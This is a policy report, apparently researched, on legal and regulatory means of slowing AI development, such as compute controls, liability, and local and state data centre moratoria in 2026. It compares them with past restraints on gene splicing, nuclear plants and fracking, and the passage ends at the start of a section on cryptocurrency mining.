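# Legal and Regulatory Ways to Restrain AI Development, Local and Central, and Their Record with Other Technologies

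## How law can slow a technology, and how to tell whether it did

Legal restraint of a technology means any legal measure that delays, limits or stops its development, even if the measure was designed for another purpose. Governments have restrained nuclear power, gene splicing, medicines and ozone-depleting chemicals in this way, and legislators and campaigners are now looking for similar ways to restrain artificial intelligence (AI). A measure's effect often differs from its purpose. *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, cites polling which found that Americans who oppose data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, mostly worry about the environment, costs and having Big Tech next door. A town council that refuses a permit for those reasons still delays an AI company.

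### Where law can act

Law can act on anything a developer needs to build a large AI model, and on any step in building and releasing it. The developer needs specialised chips, a building with enough electricity to run them, data, and a lot of money. The developer then carries out a training run, the long computation in which the model learns from the data, and afterwards releases the model or sells access to it.

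Chips are the narrowest point in the AI supply chain. Only a few companies can make the high-end ones, in fewer than 20 fabrication plants, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the supply as comparatively easy to monitor. A government can block chip exports or keep a register of who holds the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes limits built into the hardware, which would make an unauthorised training run impossible or prohibitively difficult. "Compute" is the processing power used to train or run AI models, and engineers count training compute in operations. Without changing the hardware, a legislature can also set a compute threshold in a statute, which is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. This lets lawmakers target frontier models (those at or near the highest general capability of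 their time) and leave small developers alone.

AI is subject to planning and electricity law because data centres need land, permits and a grid connection, and to copyright law because of its training data. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of economic arguments, points out that a broad enough reading of existing intellectual property law could keep firms from making money from AI, and so reduce their incentive to invest in it. Tax law affects firms' finances more directly. New York's governor plans to seek repeal of the sales tax exemptions for massive data centres, according to the WebWire press release *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*.

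Once a model is finished, law can require approval before release, forbid particular uses, or put duties on firms between the developer and the user. One proposal would make cloud companies check who their customers are, as banks must. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains why such checks are easier for training than for use. Training customers tend to be large and identifiable and to run long jobs. Use involves a great many small, often automated requests, and monitoring each one intrudes on the senders' privacy. A regulator who acts early in the chain therefore has few parties to watch but holds up harmless applications along with harmful ones. Acting later lets the regulator be more selective but leaves far more to police.

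### Who acts

A decentralised instrument is a legal power that many bodies use separately, including towns, states, courts hearing private suits, insurers and individual purchasers. A current example is the local moratorium, a temporary legal halt to an activity. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August 2026 most American states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centre construction. No one coordinates these local governments, and a developer who is blocked in one county can try the next.

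A centralised instrument is a legal power that one authority uses for a whole country, or that countries use jointly under a treaty. For example, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill that would pause AI data centres with peak loads above 20 megawatts everywhere in the United States until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation.

Some restraints are both central and local. In July 2026 New York's governor signed an order that holds up certain state environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more. The order is central from a county's point of view, but nationally it is one state acting alone. It also leaves permits from local governments untouched, as the law firm DLA Piper notes in *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), so towns still make their own permit decisions.

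A higher government can often override a lower one's law, which lawyers call preemption, but there is no government above the national level to do this. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about national regulation because the state already exists to solve coordination problems that private firms will not solve themselves, while nothing equivalent exists among states. A treaty therefore works as central regulation only while its members comply.

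### Before the harm or after it

A ban makes an activity illegal, and licensing makes it illegal until an authority approves it. Both apply before anyone is harmed. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm caused, applies afterwards, mostly through lawsuits. It can still slow development in advance, because a firm that expects to pay may test longer, postpone a release or drop a product.

The standard account of when each works better comes from the legal economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. He compares them on four factors:

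- whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk;
- whether the party could pay in full for the harm;
- whether it would face a suit at all;
- what each system costs to run.

The second and third factors matter most for very large harms. For example, a hypothetical firm with $1 billion in assets that risks doing $20 billion of harm can lose at most a twentieth of that amount. If victims have only an even chance of tracing the harm to the firm and suing, its expected payment falls to a fortieth, which gives it much too little reason to hold back. Regulation avoids this problem, but the regulator may not know how risky the activity is. In the formal model in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, either liability or regulation can be the better instrument, and using both is generally better than relying on one.

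Recent writing on AI divides along the same lines. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) observes that lawsuits linking chatbots to psychosis and suicide are taking years. It calls for a specialised agency because generalist courts lack technical expertise and cannot prevent severe harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) focuses instead on what regulators cannot foresee. Some harms emerge only when people use a system, so no list of risks drawn up beforehand will catch them all, and scholars have given comparatively little attention to who should pay afterwards. These positions are compatible, and Shavell's model would predict both complaints.

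Officials' incentives also affect how much a law slows a technology. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Rick Korzekwa (2023) of the research group AI Impacts writes that regulators are blamed when they approve something that goes badly, but get little credit when an approval goes well and escape blame for refusing something good. An approval system therefore leans towards delay, sometimes at a cost of many billions of dollars. Liability involves no official with that bias. How much it slows a firm depends on the firm's guess about what future judges and juries will decide.

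### Coverage, bite, leakage and durability

A rule can be strict on paper and change very little. Four measures help to show where its force goes.

- **Coverage** is the share of an activity that the rule applies to.
- **Bite** is the share of the covered activity that the rule in fact delays or stops.
- **Leakage** is the share of the delayed or stopped activity that moves to a place, firm or method the rule does not reach.
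- **Durability** is how long the rule lasts before it expires or someone repeals or overrides it.

The first three combine into an approximation:

share of an activity held back = coverage × bite × (1 − leakage)

In an invented example, companies plan 1,000 megawatts of data centres in a country, and a rule covers 40% of that, or 400 megawatts. The rule stops half of what it covers, or 200 megawatts, but half of the stopped capacity is built elsewhere. The rule has therefore held back 100 megawatts, or 10% of planned construction (0.4 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1). A headline reporting that the rule stopped 200 megawatts would be accurate but would overstate its effect by a factor of two.

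Researchers have already studied leakage in climate policy. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) defines carbon leakage as the rise in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the fall inside them. The ratio can exceed 100%, meaning the policy raises world emissions, or be negative, for instance when cleaner technology spreads from the regulated countries to the rest. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, pooled 25 modelling studies and found estimates from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. Estimates from trade data are lower. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, an OECD working paper on manufacturing in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020, puts the median at about 3% and the average at 14%, with much higher rates in small open economies.

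These figures count against the common assumption that whatever a government stops will happen elsewhere. They may overstate how well AI rules would work, though, because transport costs and local market conditions keep much heavy industry close to its customers, whereas a data centre can serve people far away. Some AI projects have already moved. After pushback in Memphis, a developer took a data centre project across the state line, according to the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*.

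The terms of the formula also depend on one another. In the models that Chen and colleagues pooled, a ten-point rise in the share of world emissions covered was associated with leakage about 4.7 points lower, since there were fewer places left to move to. If data centres behaved the same way, which is a big assumption, raising coverage in the invented example from 40% to 60% would cut leakage from 50% to about 41%. The share held back would then be nearly 18%, compared with 15% if leakage stayed at 50%.

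The formula leaves out durability because it concerns time. A one-year pause may only delay the same buildings by a year. The length of a pause can also be unclear. New York's governor describes the state's pause as lasting about a year, but Foley & Lardner point out in *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) that the order contains no fixed deadline. A rule's effects can also outlast the rule. Korzekwa notes that nuclear plants at first became cheaper as companies built more of them. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants and small design experiments, so builders learned more slowly how to cut costs, and the high costs then discouraged further building.

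Finally, restricting an activity may not slow the progress that depends on it by the same proportion. Holding back 10% of data centre construction, for example, may slow AI by less than 10%, because developers can give the scarce capacity to their most valuable training runs, and better software keeps reducing the capital needed for a given result.

### Why precedents are hard to read

Bite is the hardest of these measures to observe, because it depends on what would have happened without the rule. For AI that is mostly guesswork, so people turn to older technologies. But scholars have studied the rise of technologies far more than their fall, which the essay collection *Technologies in Decline* calls "innovation bias", and an invention that nobody built leaves little to study. Abandoned AI systems are also hard to trace. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) looked for them by searching an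 incident database for responses such as "scrapped" or "halted". This method finds systems that ran into public trouble, but it will tend to miss those that a company quietly dropped on its lawyers' advice.

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate historical cases in which people delayed, held back or abandoned a technology, though he says many still need much further analysis. *Paths Untaken* (2022), his essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog, describes a sample. States gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they had started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped radiological "death dust" weapons. Soviet officials cancelled OGAS, an early computer network. In England, inventors and investors reportedly avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had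 outlawed them.

Maas infers that restraint has been more common than people remember, because failed arms control is memorable while weapons that were never built get little attention. Observers also tend to assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology could never have worked. In some of his cases, the decision-makers do seem to have thought so, or to have thought the cost too high. In others, the cause was infighting or diplomatic haggling, and in a few it was real concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure. He concludes that the record is imperfect but better than a theory of pure self-interest would predict, and that law can restrain a technology in more ways than through treaties alone.

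It is unclear how far these cases support legal restraint of AI. Without a count of the attempts that failed, the 160 cases give no success rate. In nearly all the deliberate abandonments in the essay, the state was also cancelling its own programme rather than forcing private companies to give up a profitable one.

Commercial explanations are also hard to rule out. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but the weak batteries of the time could explain much of it. Korzekwa has the same worry about the three cases that AI Impacts studied in depth: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Society stood to gain enormously from each, but it is much less clear that any particular company could have captured the gain. If a company had no incentive to pursue a technology,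 its decision not to is not evidence of restraint. Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason for doubt about the cases.

The choice of cases can also skew the record. AI Impacts deliberately looked for technologies that someone had a strong incentive to pursue but did not, so its list favours cases of restraint. It marks many further entries as plausible but not investigated. The group is not neutral on the subject either, since its co-founder Katja Grace (2022) had argued in *Let’s think about slowing down AI* that not building dangerous machines deserves at least consideration. Sceptics can be just as selective, and both sides can cite the same episode. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers tend to treat the failure as a warning, but that some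 also take the episode as proof that a new technology can briefly make radical proposals politically possible.

Maas says that his list offers no blueprint, that restraining AI would not be easy, and that it may not be desirable. He argues that past restraint was easier where development was long and uncertain with nothing profitable to sell along the way, where one institution owned the whole effort, or where the public disliked the technology. In 2022 he judged these conditions absent or weaker for AI. Of these, public dislike has since grown. Brookings reports a continuing decline in trust in AI, and by July 2026 at least 100 American localities had approved pauses on data centres.

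## Local and state pauses on data centre construction

### How a town or county stops a data centre

Local governments in the United States decide what people may build on each piece of land, mainly through zoning, a map and a set of rules that reserve some plots for housing and others for farming, shops or industry. The federal government has little say in these decisions. *Resolved*, a debating brief on data centre moratoria, cites the Congressional Research Service as saying that siting, zoning and permitting are overwhelmingly state and local matters.

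A developer who wants to build on farmland therefore has to ask the council or county board to rezone it, and often needs a permit for the building as well. Local officials and residents can stop the project in several ways:

1. The council can pass a moratorium and have its staff write rules while it lasts.
2. It can put those rules into the zoning code, for example limits on noise and water use or a minimum distance from houses. Developers must then meet them or go elsewhere.
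3. It can refuse the rezoning or the permit for one particular project.
4. It can ban data centres permanently, either all of them or only those above a certain size.
5. Where the law allows a referendum, residents can take any of these decisions themselves.

Moratoriums vary widely in length. Harpersville, Alabama, chose six months and Santa Fe County, New Mexico, chose 18, while Independence County, Arkansas, adopted one that runs through 2031. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists all three as cases in which officials acted before any developer had made a specific proposal. Officials act early partly because they may not recognise a data centre when one is proposed. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) describes a guide from Cuyahoga County, Ohio, that lists warning signs, including a vague description such as "technology park",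 an applicant that is a limited liability company, and unusually high demand for water and electricity.

Moratoriums leave many projects unaffected. They delay decisions that the council has not yet made, so a developer who already has its permits can generally carry on. They also apply only within the jurisdiction that passes them. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota, where Superior's vote has no force. Moratoriums with a size threshold exempt smaller buildings. *Resolved* points out that a moratorium covering only new sites lets companies expand the campuses they already have, where the brief expects most near-term growth.

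### The wave of 2026

*Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reports that by the end of June 2026 local governments had passed more than 300 temporary and permanent bans since 2023, the vast majority of them in 2026. In August, the Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cited a count of over 530 by the news site Heatmap. In October, ABC 10 News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) gave a slightly lower number. The investment newsletter Interconnected's *Fear of AI bubble could pop the bubble* had only 183 on its dashboard in August.

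The trackers' totals differ mostly because they count different things. Heatmap counts local laws that ban or restrict data centres, so a town with two such laws can appear twice, and a law can count even if it stops no construction. The October figure counts places. Interconnected counts only moratoria that are still active. Brookings gave only a minimum in July, of 100 localities. None of the lists is complete, but they all show an increase. Interconnected's count had more than tripled since April, when it stood at 55. *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*, a blog post from the cooling company Iceotope, found at least 42 new local bans between 2 June and 29 July, about five a week.

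State bills have also shifted away from offering incentives to data centres. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026) found that about 32% of the bills he reviewed in summer 2025 would have created or increased such incentives, compared with about 11% in the 2026 legislatures. Many of the 2026 incentives rewarded developers for reducing the harm they cause.

New York was the first state to impose a pause, when Governor Kathy Hochul issued an order on 14 July covering data centres of 50 megawatts or more. Hochul intends the pause to give officials time to develop a regulatory framework. Aton reported in August that governors elsewhere were hesitant to copy her, but some New York lawmakers thought the order was too weak. By early December, a bill with stringent rules for data centres was on its way to Hochul, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s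 Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026).

Texas matters more because of how much is being built there, but its record is less consistent. In November 2025 Governor Greg Abbott called the state the "epicenter of AI development". On 3 August 2026, facing rural anger and an election, he ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the grid and paused approvals to power up large new ones. On 21 September he also told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to stop issuing permits for data centre projects. According to Cobler (2026), *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, the halt could not be lifted until the grid operator and the state water board completed their audits of planned projects, covering power, water, ownership and tax breaks.

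Four weeks later two advocacy groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, reported 35 permitting actions that the commission had taken since the order. According to *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026), the commission had fast-tracked 14 applications or assigned engineers to them, approved stormwater coverage for 11 projects, certified emissions estimates for seven and issued public notice for three. Abbott's press secretary replied that the pause applied to approving permits, not processing them, and that the commission had approved none. The commission wrote that its staff were screening applications and had paused those that fell under the order.

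The distinction between approving and processing is fair and covers many of the 35 actions, but not the stormwater approvals, which developers need before they can clear and excavate a large site. Foxhall (2026), in *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*, reports that the groups had found at least six new stormwater approvals and that the commission suspended them in response. An automated filing system had kept granting construction approvals after the governor's order. The commission eventually suspended 17, shut the system down and made developers apply on paper.

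Abbott lost the election on 3 November. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that ten days later his office told the commission the grid operator had finished gathering information, and that permitting had resumed by 16 November. The grid operator had received responses for 93% of the projects and other large users it asked about, but did not plan to publish its findings until 10 December. The halt on environmental permits had lasted less than eight weeks. One of the first approvals afterwards was for a 750-megawatt gas plant to serve a SpaceX data centre.

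The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised her own moratorium, which would last until the legislature passes protections for residents. She takes office on 19 January 2027, so developers have about two months between the two pauses to collect permits. Laws passed in the spring session would generally take effect in September.

### The November ballot

On the day Abbott lost, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres, and 40 of the results favoured limits. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review requirement for certain developments, including data centres.

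Nine of the 40 results were advisory. Of the 31 binding results, 20 were bans or moratoria: five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoria in Maine. Most of the rest either denied developers something they needed, such as the four rezonings that voters in Wilmington, Ohio, rejected, or added a requirement. Janesville, Wisconsin, for instance, now requires a public vote on a proposed data centre site if the development costs more than $450 million.

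Ohio alone had 21 of the 41 measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*), and several of the Ohio bans apply only above 25 megawatts. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where residents are already fighting a project, so 40 out of 41 probably overstates hostility in the average American town. It may not do so by much, since a Gallup survey in March found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area.

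The elections for governor could have a larger effect than the local votes. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause. These states have 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity (a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts). Thomas, whose company Cleanview sells data on these projects, notes that the candidates promised pauses and new rules rather than bans, and that the 56.7 gigawatts already under construction nationwide are less exposed. He also expected the Texas result to extend the pause there, but in the short run it had the opposite effect.

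### How much building the pauses delay

The best available test of the local moratoria comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks individual data centres. It assessed whether each project inside a moratorium area would be delayed by the moratorium. In September it estimated that about 1.5 gigawatts of capacity out of 20 faced delay. By October the estimate was about 2.3 gigawatts out of 21, or about 11%, in three projects, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*.

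The reason, as Tom's Hardware sums it up, is that the moratoria miss "the site, the permit, or the timeline". In SemiAnalysis's own account, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) explain that most of the exposed capacity either already had legal protection or did not need the affected approval until after the pause expired. For example, a six-month moratorium would have little effect on a developer who planned to apply in month eight.

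SemiAnalysis also expects 38 gigawatts of new American capacity to come online in 2027, and headlines have compared this with the 2.3 gigawatts delayed. The 38 gigawatts include capacity inside and outside moratorium areas, while the 21 gigawatts include only capacity inside those areas, which need not be due in 2027. The delayed capacity equals 6% of the 38 gigawatts, but this can't be read as the share of 2027 construction that moratoria hold back, because some of the delayed capacity may be due in other years. At the 2027 pace, American developers would add 2.3 gigawatts in about three weeks.

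If all 21 gigawatts were due in 2027 or 2028, coverage would be roughly 21%, because SemiAnalysis expects about 100 gigawatts over those two years (38 in 2027 and 62 in 2028). With a bite of 11%, local moratoria would delay about 2.3% of construction before any leakage. The share would be lower if the 21 gigawatts were spread over more years.

These figures exclude the halt on environmental permits in Texas. This is a serious omission because Barkin and colleagues expect Texas to supply close to 30% of the capacity the country adds in 2028, or more than 18 gigawatts. Just before the election, they called a prolonged freeze there the biggest single risk to their forecast. They did not think it would affect 2027 much, since builders had already started on roughly three-quarters of the capacity due that year in the top 20 states. Builders had not yet started on most of the capacity due in 2028.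 The October audit also predates the bans that voters passed in November.

Data Center Watch gives a very different impression. It reported that local opposition blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The two findings can both be right:

- Data Center Watch counts projects that local opposition of any kind disrupted, while SemiAnalysis counts only the effect of moratoria. If a developer withdraws after angry public hearings, the project belongs in the first total and not in the second.
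- Data Center Watch adds blocked and delayed projects together. A project that loses three months counts at its full value.
- One total is in dollars and the other in gigawatts. SpaceX's Texas project has a price of $24 billion and a 750-megawatt power plant. At that ratio $68 billion corresponds to only about 2.1 gigawatts, though costs vary widely and some announced values leave out the chips, so the true figure could be several times higher.

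Projects also run late for reasons unrelated to moratoria. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites figures from the research firm Sightline showing that more than a quarter of the 110 data centres due in 2025 were late, and most of the moratoria came after that. As of February 2026, Sightline's database listed only nine outright cancellations. A project delayed during a moratorium might have been delayed anyway, so even the 11% may include some delay that the moratoria did not cause.

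Both organisations have a commercial interest in the subject. SemiAnalysis sells its *Datacenter Industry Model* to the largest cloud companies, chip vendors and investors, many of which have invested heavily in the construction boom. The firm has also argued publicly against reports of a slowdown. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, published in June, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) attacked that widely repeated claim and urged people to go through every filing instead. Data Center Watch sells its quarterly report on the political risks to data centres, and a large total makes the report seem more worth buying. The project-by-project method seems better for measuring how much construction is actually held back. SemiAnalysis's customers would also want to hear about a real slowdown, and the firm did warn them about Texas. But both organisations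 charge for the detailed data, which makes it hard for outsiders to check either number.

None of this measures leakage, because the audit counts delays but doesn't track whether developers build the capacity elsewhere. Moratoria that towns pass before any project is proposed may matter more here than their immediate effect suggests. They stop no projects when they pass, but they reduce the number of places a blocked developer can move to.

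### Attempts to override the bans

A town has only the zoning powers that its state gives it, so a state legislature can take them back. It could forbid local moratoria, or declare data centres a permitted use on industrial land. Texas overrode local fracking bans in 2015, and other states have overridden local limits on housing. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) acknowledges that this approach worked for housing but argues that it is unlikely to work for data centres because they are so unpopular.

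The 2026 campaigns support that judgement. Barkin and colleagues looked at the 20 nominees for governor in ten states with a lot of planned data centre construction. Nine wanted a pause and the other 11 wanted conditions on developers, with each party split about evenly between the two positions. This suggests that few candidates would have supported forcing data centres on unwilling towns. In Texas, 23 state senators, including the Republican chair of the finance committee, back a bill to repeal the sales tax exemption for data centres.

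The federal government has tended to favour construction, but it controls only part of the process. Executive Order 14318, which *Resolved* cites, encourages developers to reuse previously developed and polluted sites. Federal agencies can speed up their own permits and offer such land, but an executive order does not change local zoning. Congress would probably have to pass a statute to override local siting decisions. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

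### Pauses as a substitute for rules

Some people who want more control over AI companies also object to moratoriums. Brookings argues that a moratorium is no substitute for oversight, and that governments still need ways to hold the companies accountable. A pause on construction puts no duties on data centres that are already running, and it does not regulate the models inside them.

Supporters reply that a pause gives officials time to write rules. Jackson and Bernard make this case and draw on 17 existing guides from governments, universities and advocacy groups that officials could use during a pause. Small towns rarely employ anyone who knows how much water a cooling system needs, and without a pause they may have to decide on a project before they find out. The Georgetown Climate Center calls moratoria "a blunt policy instrument" but distinguishes three types with different goals, and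 suggests that developers could avoid some of them by being more open and consulting early.

New York's order gives officials time to work out a regulatory framework, as supporters of pauses intend, but it is too early to judge the result. In Texas, the governor ended the pause before the grid operator had published the audit that was supposed to justify the pause.

### What this means for slowing AI

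People who vote for these bans mostly worry about electricity bills, water, noise and land, and a company can address many of those complaints by spending money. Some developers already offer credits towards household electricity bills. Barkin and colleagues are not very worried about candidates who only want to set conditions on data centres, since a developer can pay for the grid upgrade, change the cooling design or negotiate an agreement with the community, and then build. If a moratorium leads to good local rules, the town may be satisfied and the data centre may go up a year later at a somewhat higher cost. Residents would see that as a success, but anyone who supported the moratorium to slow AI would have gained only a short delay.

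The bans are also poorly targeted for that purpose. A town cannot easily tell a building that will train a frontier model from one that will store photographs, and it has no reason to care, because both use water and make noise. Thresholds of 25 or 50 megawatts pick out large sites, but size is only a loose guide to what they are used for. The less AI progress depends on compute, the less a given loss of construction slows it.

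Local motives broaden the coalition against data centres. People can oppose a gas plant near their homes without accepting any argument about the dangers of advanced AI, which helps explain why the bans have passed in both Republican and Democratic areas. Campaigners who worry about AI can join such a coalition, but they cannot count on it to last once developers have met the local demands.

State permits look like the stronger restraint. Developers facing long waits for a grid connection increasingly build their own gas plants, and SemiAnalysis' *US Grid Constraints Towards 40GW* forecasts that on-site equipment will power well over half of new American data centres from 2028. Each gas plant needs an air permit, often from an agency the governor controls. A governor who withholds these permits can therefore hold up projects across the state, including some that already have their town's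 approval, though the next governor can issue the permits just as easily. Oregon is now trying a longer freeze than Texas did. On 9 October it extended an earlier freeze on the use of state land to cover air and water-discharge permits, and that freeze is due to last until 1 July 2027.

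## Local and state bans on gene splicing, nuclear plants, fracking and cryptocurrency mining

American towns and states have used similar powers against other technologies, and most of those attempts are old enough that their outcomes are known. Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some gene-splicing experiments in 1976, and California stopped approving new nuclear plants the same year. Towns in New York and Texas voted to keep out fracking, and New York later restricted cryptocurrency mining. China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining was national, but it is the only case here in which researchers tracked month by month where the activity went.

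### Gene splicing in Cambridge

Recombinant DNA research, or gene splicing, joins genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object because he worried that the altered virus could end up in a bacterium that lives in the human gut (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). In 1974 Berg and other leading biologists asked their colleagues to voluntarily stop certain experiments. The halt lasted until February 1975, when about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on terms for resuming.

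In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines that ranked experiments by the physical containment they needed, from P1 to P4. Harvard was planning a laboratory for riskier experiments. After two packed hearings, the Cambridge city council voted 5–4 on 7 July 1976 for a three-month moratorium. It covered only P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium by four months, as The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports, and appointed a board of citizens to study the risks.

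The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25. In January 1977 it concluded unanimously that the work could go ahead under rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The Cambridge City Council then unanimously passed an ordinance that required laboratories to write a safety manual, submit it to a new city biohazards committee and train their staff. Even Alfred Vellucci, who had led the campaign for a ban as mayor, voted for it.

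The moratorium probably delayed little research at Harvard. The university had not yet built the laboratory when the council voted, and finished it more than two years after announcing the project. By then the NIH was about to relax its guidelines so far that none of Harvard's planned experiments would need the building. Like many data centre moratoria, this one ended before the developer needed to do what it blocked.

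Elsewhere, the federal guidelines delayed one team by less than three months on one of the most competitive problems in the field. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* describes how Axel Ullrich, a researcher in San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene in early 1977 using a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March and repeated the work with a certified carrier after 18 April. The laboratory's directors announced the result on 23 May.

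Several other local governments passed moratoria on gene splicing. Harvard wanted the federal government to take over setting the standards, largely because of its friction with Cambridge. In March 1977 most people involved expected Congress to legislate. Members introduced two bills and then fourteen more over the next few years, but none became law. Worries about the hazards of gene splicing faded in the early 1980s.

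Cambridge is now a centre of the biotechnology industry, so the ordinance did not drive the industry away. Cambridge Day, looking back after 50 years, credits the debate and the ordinance with leading to the boom in the city's Kendall Square. Clear rules may well have reassured companies, but two of the world's leading research universities were already there, so it is hard to say how much the ordinance added.

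### California's condition on nuclear plants

In 1976, California's legislature passed a moratorium on new nuclear plants with no end date. The state energy commission may not certify a new plant until it finds that the federal government has approved a technology for disposing of the waste. A companion section required the commission to check, for each plant, that there would be enough room to store spent fuel in the meantime.

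The law was open to challenge because Congress had given the federal government sole control of nuclear safety. Two utilities sued, and in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld California's moratorium. The Court accepted the state's argument that the moratorium had an economic purpose, since reactors without a permanent place for their waste might become unpredictably expensive or have to shut down. According to a law review article by Reilly, the federal government alone regulates the safety of building and running a plant, while states decide whether the power is needed and what it may cost.

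A state can therefore block a reactor over cost but not over safety, even though nuclear waste plainly raises both concerns. Tarlock (1983), a law professor, approved of the outcome but criticised the Court for giving little useful guidance on when federal law displaces state law. In practice, legislators who fear an accident can pass the same ban if they write a believable case about cost into the law.

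It is much harder to say how many reactors the law prevented. By the end of the 1970s, utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors across the United States, even in states with no such law, so California might have built no more anyway. The state's utilities also finished the reactors they had already started at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre. California still imports some nuclear electricity because its utilities own part of the Palo Verde plant in Arizona.

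It is clearer why the law lasted. Neither the industry nor the governor could meet its condition, and decades later the federal government had still not opened a permanent repository for spent fuel. The Texas halt on data centre permits also had a condition, but the governor's own office could declare it met.

### Fracking bans in New York and Texas

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, releases oil and gas from shale rock by pumping in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure. Courts have disagreed about whether towns have the power to ban it. Akin Gump's *Denton Becomes First Texas City to Ban Hydraulic Fracturing* notes that New York's courts upheld municipal bans, while in West Virginia state law overrode Morgantown's ban.

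New York State then went further than its towns. It had withheld permits for large-scale fracking since 2008 while officials studied the effects. Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration announced a statewide ban in December 2014, and the legislature wrote it into statute in 2020.

Denton, a Texas city of about 123,000 people, first tried to regulate drilling. Operators replied that 11,000 acres, about a fifth of the city's surface, already had approval for oil and gas development, and that they could follow the rules in force when that land was registered in 2004. According to GreenSource Texas, this claim led residents to ask for a complete ban. The ban passed on 4 November 2014 with 59% of the vote.

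The state's land office and the Texas Oil & Gas Association sued within hours, arguing that drilling was for state agencies to regulate. The legislature acted before any court had ruled on the ban. According to Ballotpedia's *Texas House Bill 40 (2015)*, members introduced a bill in March to take oil and gas regulation away from cities, and it passed the House by 125 to 20 and the Senate by 24 to 7. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 18 May 2015. Hart Energy quotes him saying the law would spare Texas a "patchwork quilt of regulations". One operator was fracking in Denton again before the council repealed the ban, which ACOEL, an association of environmental lawyers, dates to 17 June. Eleven years later, Abbott halted data centre permits.

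Texas was already the country's largest gas producer, and by the early 2020s it was producing considerably more than in 2014. New York's output was tiny by comparison and continued a decline that had begun in the mid-2000s. Neither trend directly measures the effect of a ban. Denton is one city in a very large state, so even a permanent ban there would hardly have changed the Texas total. New York's decline came from older, conventional wells, whereas the ban stopped companies from drilling new ones in the shale.

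Pennsylvania is a better comparison for New York. It lies over the same Marcellus shale, allowed fracking and became the second-largest gas-producing state, so New York probably gave up a substantial industry. The gas under New York stayed in the ground, but drilling companies could take their rigs and money across the state line, so the ban affected American gas production much less than it affected New York's.

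### New York's limit on cryptocurrency mining

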